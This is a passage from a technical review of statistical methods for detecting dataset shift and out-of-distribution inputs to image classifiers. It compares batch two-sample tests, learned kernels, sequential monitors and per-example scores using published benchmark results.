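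The distribution of inputs can change while the distribution of outputs stays the same, so a test on the outputs can miss a shift. As Wang, Xu and Tang (2024) explain in *Half-KFN*, equal output distributions only guarantee that each group of inputs that share an output is equally common in the source and the target. The inputs within each group can still change. For example, if a classifier gives the same probabilities to ginger cats and grey cats, no test on its outputs can detect a shift from a mix of both to only ginger cats. The same limitation applies to any representation that maps different inputs to the same output.

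A test on a classifier's outputs can miss some shifts even when the confusion matrix is invertible. Such a matrix makes the class proportions recoverable from the predictions, but the classifier still maps many different images to the same output. Detecting a change in the outputs is equivalent to detecting covariate shift only under label shift with no new classes, so Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they say an invertible matrix is enough. For example, if foxes replace equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the classifier calls half of the foxes cats and the other half dogs, the predicted proportions stay the same.

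The predicted class contains less information than the softmax outputs. For example, noise might lower the classifier's confidence from 0.99 to 0.6 without changing the predicted classes. A chi-squared test on the predicted classes would miss this shift, but a KS test on the softmax outputs could detect it.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that one can trivially construct shifts their representations miss, but they speculate that such shifts are very rare unless someone designs them. This is an assumption, so the case for using BBSD beyond label shift depends on experiments.

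Embeddings from a model pretrained on other data, such as CLIP, can be used in the same procedure. They may preserve differences that a classifier trained for the task ignores, such as the colour of a cat. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the model is fixed before the batch arrives. But an embedding usually has hundreds of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0001. In the Gaussian example above, the power of MMD would be about 46% at 512 dimensions, compared with 99% at 32. A richer representation therefore covers more kinds of shift but may need a larger batch to detect each one.

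### What Failing Loudly found

*Failing Loudly* was an early systematic comparison of these methods. Rabanser and colleagues combined the eight representations with suitable tests to make 14 detectors, and ran them on ten types of simulated shift in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, a standard image model of the time. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from small images and small networks, but later papers still use them as a baseline. The table gives the share of shifts detected by seven of the 14, averaged over all types, strengths and affected shares:

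| Representation | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Trained autoencoder | KS | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted class | chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |
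| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |

Softmax outputs with KS tests were the best combination overall. The best MMD variant, which used the untrained autoencoder, was close behind at 100 images. Each figure averages about 300 runs, so a difference of four percentage points could be chance. The gap was wider at 1,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests matched MMD despite the Bonferroni correction.

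On the softmax outputs themselves, KS tests detected far more than MMD did. One likely reason is that a confident classifier gives most classes a probability very close to zero. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it responds if these probabilities rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, even though the distances MMD uses hardly change.

The averages combine very easy shifts with very hard ones. These are the rates for softmax outputs with KS tests:

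| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small rotation, move and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Large rotation, move and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Class removal | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium image change with class removal | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Only images of one class, some of them altered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

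Class removal was among the hardest shifts to detect, even though it is pure label shift, the case for which BBSD has a proof. The proof guarantees that the output distribution changes, but not by how much. Suppose that the classifier is always right and both samples are the same size. Removing all of one of ten classes then produces a KS statistic of 0.10 for that class, removing half produces about 0.05, and removing a tenth produces about 0.01. With ten outputs, the Bonferroni rule requires a statistic of 0.24 at 100 images, 0.08 at 1,000 and 0.02 at 10,000. The test should therefore detect almost none of these three shifts at 100 images, one at 1,000 and two at 10,000. The observed detection rates of 7%, 40% and 70% fit this prediction well.

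Detection also depends on the choice of test. A chi-squared test on ten perfectly predicted classes would detect the complete removal of one class in roughly half of all batches of 100, because it compares the class counts directly. Averaged across shifts, however, the chi-squared test was among the weakest methods, because the predicted class carries little information about most other shifts.

Detection also depended heavily on the share of examples affected. At 1,000 images, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 54% of shifts when 10% of the examples were affected and 84% when all were. The 54% overstates how well the test detects shifts that affect few examples, because for two of the ten shift types the 10% figure describes only part of the shift. One type altered half of all images regardless of what share of a class was removed, and the other kept only images of a single class and varied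 how many were altered. The test detected both every time at 1,000 images, and without them the rate at 10% is about 43%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might work better when few examples are affected, but they did not test a per-example detector.

The difference between MNIST's official training and test images involves the digit 6. Many of the images that the domain classifier scored as most unusual were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Rabanser and colleagues chose this digit after looking at the data, which makes the p-value too small, but multiplying it by ten to correct for the ten digits would still leave it far below the threshold. They judged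 the shift harmless.

### A reproduction in 2026

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the study to validate their code before using it on an online retailer's tables. They reran three of the baselines: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on sparse random projections, and MMD. Averaged over batch sizes, each method's detection rate differed from the original by three to five percentage points. The largest differences were for random projections, where the new rates were about 14 points lower at both 10 and 1,000 images. Pullu and colleagues attribute the gap at 10 images to the few values the KS statistic can take with so small a batch, and cannot fully explain the gap at 1,000.

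The replication did not rerun the softmax outputs, so it does not confirm the main finding of *Failing Loudly*. Its results do suggest why a classifier's outputs helped. For adversarial changes on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, both KS baselines detected nothing and MMD detected 7%. In the original study, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 83% of adversarial changes across the two datasets. Such changes barely alter the pixels but are designed to alter the classifier's output. When shifts combined image changes with class removal, all three baselines detected 100% on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. The original softmax test detected all of these shifts on both datasets.

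In the reproduction, the batch size needed to detect a shift also rose steeply as the share of affected images fell. For noise, the median p-value of KS tests on raw pixels fell below 0.05 at 50 images when every image was noisy, at 200 when half were, and at 10,000 when a tenth were. Theory predicts a hundredfold increase for a tenfold smaller share. The observed increase was 200-fold, which is consistent with the prediction because Pullu and colleagues tested no sizes between 1,000 and 10,000.

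### A test for small affected shares

Averages are a poor way to detect a few very unusual examples. Wang and colleagues designed Half-KFN, short for half k-farthest neighbour, for batches in which only 1% to 10% of the examples have shifted. It works on softmax outputs in three steps:

1. Pool the reference sample and the batch, and group the examples by predicted class.
2. For each reference example, find the k examples in its group whose outputs are farthest from its own.
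3. Calculate the share of these farthest neighbours that come from the batch.

With samples of equal size, this share should be about one half if nothing has changed. Shifted images often receive unusual, less confident outputs, which makes them the farthest neighbours of many reference examples. A handful of them can therefore raise the statistic substantially. For the same reason, a few odd images in the reference sample could hide a shift. The name includes "half" because only reference examples are used as starting points. The farthest neighbours of shifted examples can come from either sample, so including them would dilute the signal.

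In a simulation with three classes and 500 examples on each side, Wang and colleagues added strong noise to 1% of the batch. Half-KFN with a permutation test detected the shift in 37% of runs, MMD in 5% and a nearest-neighbour test in 9%. With noise added to 5% of the batch, the rates were 99%, 7% and 11%. The simulation favours Half-KFN because the noise had a standard deviation of 20 while each class filled an interval only 1 wide, which made the affected examples extreme outliers.

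The results on images varied more. With 500 images in each sample and 5% of images affected, the test's average p-value for rotated, moved and rescaled images was 0.01 on MNIST, compared with 0.24 for MMD. On CIFAR-10, the test's average p-value was 0.39, not far from the 0.5 expected when nothing has changed.

Wang and colleagues report much higher power for a second version that averages the statistic over ten resamples and compares it with a normal distribution. In the simulation, it detected a 1% shift every time with 500 examples. But it draws each resample from the full datasets, so at the same stated sample size it may use up to ten times as much data as the other methods. The comparison also omits KS tests on softmax outputs, the strongest method in *Failing Loudly*, so it does not show that Half-KFN is better than the simplest alternative on the same representation.

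## Tests that train a model to separate the samples

An analyst can train a model on the reference sample and the batch together to learn what separates them, instead of choosing a representation in advance. This requires enough data for the model to learn from, and it takes computing time because most of these tests require new training for every new batch.

### The classifier two-sample test

If two samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance at telling which sample an example came from. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the use of this fact as a test to work by Friedman in the early 2000s. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed a simple version:

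1. Label the reference examples 0 and an equal number of batch examples 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training half and a held-out half.
3. Train a domain classifier on the training half to predict the label.
4. Count its correct predictions on the held-out half.
5. Calculate the probability of doing at least that well by guessing.

When nothing has changed, each held-out prediction is right with probability one half, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution. The test needs held-out data because a flexible network can memorise its training examples and perfectly separate two samples from the same population. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the original proposal, in which the classifier is trained and scored on the complete pooled sample. That approach gives a valid p-value only if the analyst retrains the classifier after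 every shuffle of a permutation test.

With 50 held-out examples, the accuracy of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Rejecting chance performance at the two-sided 5% level therefore requires an accuracy of about 64% under the normal approximation, or 66% (33 correct answers) under the exact binomial test.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power. If the classifier's true accuracy is a and there are n held-out examples, then for a one-sided test at the 5% level

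power ≈ Φ( (√n (a − 0.5) − 0.82) / √(a(1 − a)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula shows what the split costs. In an earlier example, the mean of a score moved by half a standard deviation, and a test on the average score of 50 reference and 50 batch images had a power of 80%. If the test can use only half of each sample, its power falls to 55%. If it counts correct predictions instead of averaging scores, its power falls to 40%, because even the best possible classifier is right only 60% of the time on this shift. The exact binomial test has a power of only about one third. It needs 32 correct answers, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, since a threshold of 31 would give 5.9%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* names the same two weaknesses, the loss of data to training and the discrete statistic.

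All of these figures are for the best possible classifier, and one trained on only 50 examples will usually be worse. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the choice of split as a trade-off, because a larger training share improves the classifier but leaves fewer examples for the test.

A shift is much harder to detect when it affects only a small share of the examples. Suppose 10% of a batch is unmistakably foreign and the rest is unchanged. The best classifier identifies the foreign examples but can only guess on the rest, so its accuracy is 55%. Detecting the shift with 80% power then requires about 620 held-out examples, plus more for training. If only 1% of the batch is foreign, it requires about 62,000 held-out examples.

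The published results reflect these drawbacks. In *Failing Loudly*, the domain classifier detected 21% of shifts at 100 images and 51% at 1,000. It did worse than KS tests on softmax outputs at both sizes, and worse even than KS tests on raw pixels at 100 images.

Domain classifiers do well when the shift is large and data are plentiful, as in the hospital simulations of Koch and colleagues. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with only 20 hidden units to separate conference papers on different topics, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning. Their test had a power of 100% on all five pairs of topics, with 138 to 394 held-out papers, while MMD's power ranged from 88% to 100%.

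### Learning the kernel

Counting correct predictions discards the classifier's confidence, so a confident prediction on an obviously foreign image counts the same as a lucky guess on an ordinary one. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the accuracy test is nearly a special case of MMD. If the kernel is 1/4 when the classifier assigns both examples to one chosen sample, and 0 otherwise, MMD equals the distance between the accuracy and one half. Replacing that kernel with the product of the two classifier scores makes the test compare average scores, which reflect the classifier's confidence.

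Liu and colleagues go further and learn the kernel itself. Let φ be a neural network that turns an input into a list of features, κ a Gaussian kernel on those features, and κ₀ a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. Their deep kernel is

k(a, b) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(a), φ(b)) + ε] κ₀(a, b)

Two examples are similar if both their features and their raw values are close. The small constant ε keeps some of the plain kernel, so the test can in principle still detect a difference that the network's features don't capture.

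Training φ to make MMD as large as possible would be a mistake, because a kernel can increase MMD and its random variation together. For large samples, the power depends mainly on

J = MMD² / σ

where σ measures the random variation of the estimated MMD² when the distributions differ. The analyst estimates J on a training half of the data and adjusts the network to increase it. A permutation test on the other half then gives the p-value, with the kernel held fixed. Since J depends on both distributions, every new batch requires a newly trained network, as it does for the classifier test.

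A learned kernel helps most when the difference between the distributions varies across the input space. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, both distributions consist of nine clusters with the same centres. The source clusters are round, while each target cluster is stretched in its own way. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity in the same way everywhere, so no single bandwidth suits all nine clusters, whereas a deep kernel can adapt to each. The deep kernel had higher power in this simulation, and across their experiments training on J gave higher power than training a classifier. Liu and colleagues attribute the second result to the fact that the classifier test applies a finished decision rule to the held-out half, while the deep kernel test uses a learned representation but still fits the separating function to the held-out examples.

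Training a network on a batch of 50 examples remains difficult. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) first trains kernels on many related tasks, so the analyst only has to adapt the result to the new batch. For CIFAR-10, each task is to separate 100 images of one class from 100 of another, and there are 45 possible pairs of classes. The kernel is likely to help only if the new shift resembles the differences between those classes.

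Monitoring also tends to produce a large reference sample and a small batch, but the theory behind J assumed equal sizes. Liu and colleagues trained on equal subsamples, which wastes reference data. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (Wei, Jalali and Sutherland, 2025) derives the variance of the MMD estimate for any two sample sizes, and from that a version of J that uses all the data. The estimate's random variation still depends mainly on the size of the smaller sample.

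### Comparing the losses of fitted models

H-divergence, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making* (2022), does not train a model to separate the samples. It asks how well one model can serve both. The analyst chooses a type of model and a loss, and fits the model to the reference sample, to the batch and to the two pooled. One version of the divergence is

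(lowest loss on the pooled data) − (average of the lowest losses on the two separate samples)

If the distributions are equal, a single model fits the pool as well as separate models fit the parts, and the difference is zero.

The choice of loss determines which shifts the divergence can detect. If the model is a single number and the loss is the squared distance to it, the lowest expected loss is the variance. The divergence is then a quarter of the squared difference in means, so it is zero when only the spread changes. With the logarithmic loss and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal.

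For each new batch, the analyst must fit one model to the batch and another to the pool, but can reuse the reference model. A permutation test with 100 shuffles adds 200 fits, because each shuffle creates two new samples but leaves the pool unchanged. This is practical for a simple density model but takes a lot of compute for a deep network.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1

Liu and colleagues also evaluated deep kernels on the subtle but harmful shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and *Meta Two-Sample Testing* adopted their protocol. Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, used the same shift to evaluate a method that works without training a model or splitting the data.

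A kernel implicitly maps each example into a high-dimensional space, and MMD compares the two samples' means in that space. The kernel likelihood-ratio test also compares their covariances. It models each sample as a Gaussian in that space and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. In theory, this divergence is infinite whenever the distributions behind the samples differ. With finite data, the method needs a regularisation constant to keep the divergence finite. A permutation test sets the threshold.

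Santoro and Panaretos drew 75 pairs of samples at each size. Their comparison included a regularised MMD, which scales the difference in means by the samples' covariance, and an MMD test that combines several bandwidths:

| Images per sample | Kernel likelihood ratio | Regularised MMD | MMD, several bandwidths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21% | 17% | 7% |
| 500 | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| 750 | 61% | 51% | 18% |
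| 1,000 | 82% | 78% | 29% |

Even the best of these tests needs about 1,000 images to detect this harmful shift reliably. At that size, its lead over regularised MMD is within random error, but both clearly outperform plain MMD. CIFAR-10.1 contains only about 2,000 images, so each image appears in about half of the draws at the largest sample size. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the tests would perform on another newly collected set. Santoro and Panaretos did not compare their method with deep kernels or domain classifiers.

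The method tries 42 combinations of seven regularisation constants and six bandwidths, so the Bonferroni rule requires a p-value below 0.0012. The image experiments used 200 shuffles, which cannot give a p-value below about 0.005. If these experiments also used all 42 combinations, the formal guarantee does not hold, although the measured false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% look acceptable.

Their simulations, with 100 examples in each sample, show more clearly that using the covariances helps detect changes in spread and correlation, with little or no gain for shifts in means. When the means of two coordinates out of 1,500 moved by one standard deviation, the new test detected 34% of shifts and the MMD test 35%. When the variance of five coordinates tripled, the rates were 83% and 17%. When the correlation between 500 coordinates rose from 0.5 to 0.6, they were 72% and 4%. The computing time for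 each shuffle grows with the cube of the total number of examples, so doubling both samples makes it about eight times as long.

### Finding the examples typical of the new data

A domain classifier can also show what has changed. With equal samples, its output for an input x estimates

f(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An output of 0.9 means that such inputs are nine times as common in the target as in the source. Sorting the held-out batch examples by this output puts those most typical of the new data at the top. If foxes make up 10% of a batch that otherwise contains the usual cats and dogs, an ideal classifier gives the foxes an output of 1 and the cats and dogs 0.47. Rabanser and colleagues used this kind of ranking on MNIST and found that the digit 6 stood out.

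Lopez-Paz and Oquab add that the classifier's structure, such as the weights of a linear model, can show which features separate the samples. They also note that its accuracy, unlike an MMD value, has a direct meaning, because it reflects the share of examples the classifier can tell apart.

MMD with a learned kernel can provide a similar ranking. For each example, the analyst subtracts its average similarity to the reference sample from its average similarity to the batch, then sorts the examples by the difference.

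The classifier ranks examples even when nothing has changed, so the ranking is worth examining only if the test has rejected the null hypothesis. The top-ranked examples are also not necessarily OOD. If a batch has 70% cats instead of 50%, ordinary cats will rank first. A classifier can be evaluated fairly only on held-out examples, so to rank the rest of the batch, the analyst can swap the training and held-out halves and train a second classifier.

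### Testing a stream

Deployed models often receive data continuously, and a test that runs every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Adding each day's data to a growing batch and retesting makes the results dependent, but a test that keeps the 5% threshold will still eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

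The analyst could apply the Bonferroni rule to a year of tests, which lowers the daily significance level to 0.00014. With 500 held-out examples a day, this raises the accuracy required for an alarm from 53.7% to 58.1%, so the monitor misses smaller shifts. The rule also requires a fixed end date.

*Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang et al., 2022) describes a domain classifier that learns continuously. For each new example, the classifier first predicts whether it comes from the source or the stream, then trains on it. Every example is used for both testing and training, so the method needs no held-out set. Because the classifier keeps adapting, the method also suits shifts that develop gradually or later reverse.

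The order of the two steps protects the false-alarm rate. If a coin toss decides whether the next example comes from the source or the stream, and both have the same distribution, the classifier is right half of the time, whatever it has learned so far. A monitor can use this with a betting rule, which is not specific to Jang and colleagues. The rule starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 after each correct prediction and by 0.8 after each wrong one. On unchanged data the average factor is 1, so the probability that the score reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. If a shift lets the classifier reach 60% accuracy, the score typically reaches 20 after about 150 predictions.

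### Near enough instead of identical

With enough data, all of these tests can detect differences too small to matter. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, replace the null hypothesis of equality with one that allows a tolerance:

distance between p and q ≤ tolerance

Their distance adjusts MMD² for how tightly each distribution clusters. For a kernel whose largest value is 1, it is

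distance = MMD² / (4 − mean similarity of two source examples − mean similarity of two target examples)

The result lies between 0 and 1. For the same MMD², the distance is greater when the examples within each distribution are similar to each other, because Zhou and colleagues found the two samples easier to tell apart then.

A permutation test cannot set the threshold here because it requires examples from the two samples to be interchangeable, and the new null hypothesis allows the distributions to differ. Zhou and colleagues instead use a normal approximation and report a shift when the estimated distance exceeds the tolerance by more than 1.645 standard errors. In their benchmarks, the adjusted distance improved power only modestly over MMD². At a tolerance of 0.5, for example, average power over five datasets was 95.1%, compared with 92.4% for MMD².

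To choose the tolerance, the analyst can measure the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. If no such pair exists, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding noise to the source data up to the largest amount that still seems negligible. The kernel has to stay the same for every comparison, so once the analyst has chosen it, the test needs no new training for each batch.

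They tried this on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for the same 1,000 classes. For each class, they measured how much a ResNet-50 classifier's average confidence differed between the two datasets. They sorted the classes by this gap into ten groups of 100 and used the fourth group, with an average gap of 0.186, to set the tolerance. The test used image features and no labels. With samples of 150 images, it rejected about 5% of the time for groups with the same or a smaller gap, and increasingly often for groups with larger gaps.

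Zhou and colleagues read a result below the threshold as "within tolerance". As with any test, this is safe only if the power is high. To show that two datasets are close, an analyst would have to reverse the hypotheses and reject the claim that the distance exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance also limits distance rather than loss of accuracy, so a shift beyond it can be harmless, and a less visible change could still move many images across the classifier's decision boundary.

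## Scoring single examples

Domain classifiers and kernel tests need a batch of inputs to detect a difference, but a per-example detector scores each input as it arrives, using only a fixed model and the source data.

### From a score to a verdict

If low scores mark strange inputs, the analyst can set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the scores in a reference sample, for example the 50th lowest of 1,000. The detector flags any new input that scores at or below the threshold. Apart from rounding, this is the same as flagging an input when the ranking p-value of Bates and colleagues is at most 0.05.

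This procedure uses no OOD examples, so it controls the false-alarm rate but not the power. For example, a randomly generated score would flag 5% of source inputs and only 5% of OOD inputs. The false-alarm rate is an estimate, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 reference examples.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

A neural classifier first turns the input into a list of features, h, and then computes one number per class, the logit zₖ. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

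pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (sum over j of exp(zⱼ))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities as a score, because it tends to be lower for out-of-distribution inputs than for inputs the classifier labels correctly.

Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

entropy = −(sum over k of pₖ log pₖ)

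The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has probability 1, and largest when all classes are equally likely. The probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. High entropy suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

The energy score uses the logits before the softmax function normalises them:

energy score = log(sum over k of exp(zₖ))

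This is the negative of what *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) calls energy, so low scores again indicate unusual inputs. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level.

The two scores can give opposite verdicts. Take a classifier for cats, dogs and aeroplanes, and two inputs:

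| Input | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, −9 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 5.31 |
| B | 3, −1, −2 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 3.02 |

Suppose the 5% thresholds are 0.80 for the softmax probability and 4 for the energy score. The softmax score then flags A and accepts B, while the energy score does the opposite. The energy score is right about both if A is a blurred photograph of a pet and B is an unrelated object that slightly resembles a cat, but the softmax score is right about both if A is a fox with features of both cats and dogs and B is a cat in poor light.

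### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of each class. Let μₖ be the mean of the features in class k, and Σ the covariance of the features around their class means. The squared distance to class k is

d²ₖ = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

If the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared differences, with each difference measured in standard deviations. The detector flags inputs that are far from their nearest class. The formula suits features that form a Gaussian cloud around each class mean, with the same shape for every class.

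The distance is less useful when a foreign input differs from the training data in only a few directions. With 512 Gaussian features, the squared distance of an ordinary example from its own class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A new class that lies five standard deviations away in one direction adds only 25. The relative Mahalanobis distance reduces this noise by subtracting d²₀, the squared distance under a single Gaussian for all classes together:

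relative distance = (smallest d²ₖ) − d²₀

The two terms cancel in directions where the classes do not differ. If only ten directions separate the classes, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of at most about six, so an increase of nearly 25 in one of the ten is easy to detect. But the subtraction also hides foreign inputs that are unusual only in the other 502 directions.

Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of the classes. They usually scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example. A large distance means few training examples resemble the input. The detector must store the training features and search them for each input, and Zhang and colleagues note that this can take a lot of memory and time.

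ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It applies principal component analysis to the training features, and the length r of the part of h outside the main directions shows how poorly the input fits their pattern. ViM treats this residual as the logit of an imaginary extra class, αr. It sets the constant α so that, on average over the training data, the extra logit equals the largest real one. The OOD score is the probability of the extra class:

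exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + sum over k of exp(zₖ))

If αr is 4 for both inputs in the table above, the score is 0.21 for A and 0.73 for B. ViM therefore gives an input a high score, marking it as unusual, if its residual is large compared with its energy score.

### Likelihood under a generative model

The null hypothesis for a single input x is that it comes from p, so an obvious score is the density p(x). A generative model estimates this density from the training inputs, without using labels, and the detector flags inputs whose estimated density is low.

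Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that using low likelihood to detect out-of-distribution examples can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density, on CIFAR-10, and it gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The test images needed about 3.5 bits per pixel value under the model and the house numbers about 2.4, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images.

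Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the pixel values of SVHN, which have a similar mean to those of CIFAR-10 but vary less around it. Suppose, for example, that each source input has 3,072 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the foreign inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The foreign inputs lie closer to the peak of the source density, so their average log-likelihood under it is 1,152 higher than that of source inputs.

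In this example the foreign inputs are still easy to detect, because almost no source input lies so close to the peak. The squared length of a source input is about 3,072, give or take 78, while a foreign input's is about 768. Typicality tests use this idea and flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. They fail if the foreign likelihoods match those of the source.

Another explanation is that a model can predict most pixels of a smooth image from their neighbours, so it gives the image a high likelihood whatever the image shows. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models* (Serrà et al., 2020) therefore corrects the likelihood for how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the image.

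Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider estimation error a more plausible explanation for the foreign images' high likelihoods than a high true density. A very small error is enough. Suppose a model is a mixture of 99.9% of the true source distribution and 0.1% of the foreign one. Its average log-likelihood on source data is at most 0.001 below the best possible, so training would hardly correct the error. Yet its log-likelihood on foreign inputs is only 6.9 lower than that of a model of the foreign distribution itself, and can still be far higher than its log-likelihood on source inputs.

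Zhang and colleagues left generative detectors out of OpenOOD because they knew of none shown to scale to ImageNet, and because such detectors were generally less competitive than classifier-based ones.

### Where classifier-based scores fail

A classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved this for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. Such a network is linear within each of many regions. When an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor t, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the largest logit and any other normally grows in proportion to t. For two classes and a gap of 0.5t, the confidence is 62% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995%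 at t = 20.

The energy score usually rises too, so it accepts the same inputs. The Mahalanobis distance can detect these inputs because it grows with the size of the features. A nearest-neighbour detector may miss them, because scaling the features to length 1 discards their size. Pixel values have fixed limits, so real images cannot be arbitrarily far away, but the classifier can still make confident mistakes on them, as with the aeroplane it confuses with a cat or a dog.

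A score based on features or logits cannot detect a shift that leaves them unchanged, and a batch test on a representation has the same limitation. If a new scanner alters the colours of a slide in a way the network ignores, the score stays the same. The predictions do too, so the shift is harmless unless the correct labels have changed.

Most changes in appearance affect the features somewhat. In the IS-OOD experiments of Long and colleagues, moderate changes in style made new classes slightly harder to detect, and the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell by about two percentage points for each level of covariate change. With generated images in drastic styles such as paper cut-outs, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance instead rose by 2.9 points per level, probably because the style itself looked unfamiliar.

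A detector that responds to style also flags images of known classes in a new style. Zhang and colleagues counted such images as in-distribution in their full-spectrum tests, and the near-OOD AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-1K fell from 76% to 61%. Some of the extra flags may still be useful, since the classifier is also less accurate on these images.

### What theory rules out

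Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also proved that no detector can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter. For any detector, the new distribution could consist of only the source inputs that the detector accepts. This distribution differs from p, but the detector flags none of its examples. If the new distribution instead consists of the half of the source inputs with the most ordinary scores, the detector's AUROC is 25%, which is worse than guessing.

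Similar distributions could arise in practice, for example if a hospital stopped receiving its most difficult cases. Choosing a score, like choosing a representation for a batch test, therefore requires some idea of what data may arrive.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when training on labelled source data alone can succeed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, for every source and foreign distribution in a given family. A stronger version of the definition requires this for every proportion of foreign inputs.

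This requires a single model that is best for both source and foreign inputs, which is usually impossible if the two distributions overlap. Suppose that close-up photographs of fur make up 10% of source inputs and 40% of foreign ones, and that source and foreign close-ups are otherwise indistinguishable. If s is the share of foreign inputs, accepting the close-ups causes errors on 0.4s of all inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 0.1(1 − s). Accepting them is better only if s is below 20%, but s cannot be estimated from the training data, which contain no foreign inputs.

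Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions are separate, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the models have limited complexity. It becomes learnable if the distributions are separate, the number of possible inputs is finite and the class of models is rich enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so the result is little help in predicting how a detector will perform with a realistic amount of data.

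### Results on OpenOOD

Version 1.5, released in 2023, was still the latest release of *OpenOOD* in June 2026. Its tables give these AUROCs in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
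| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

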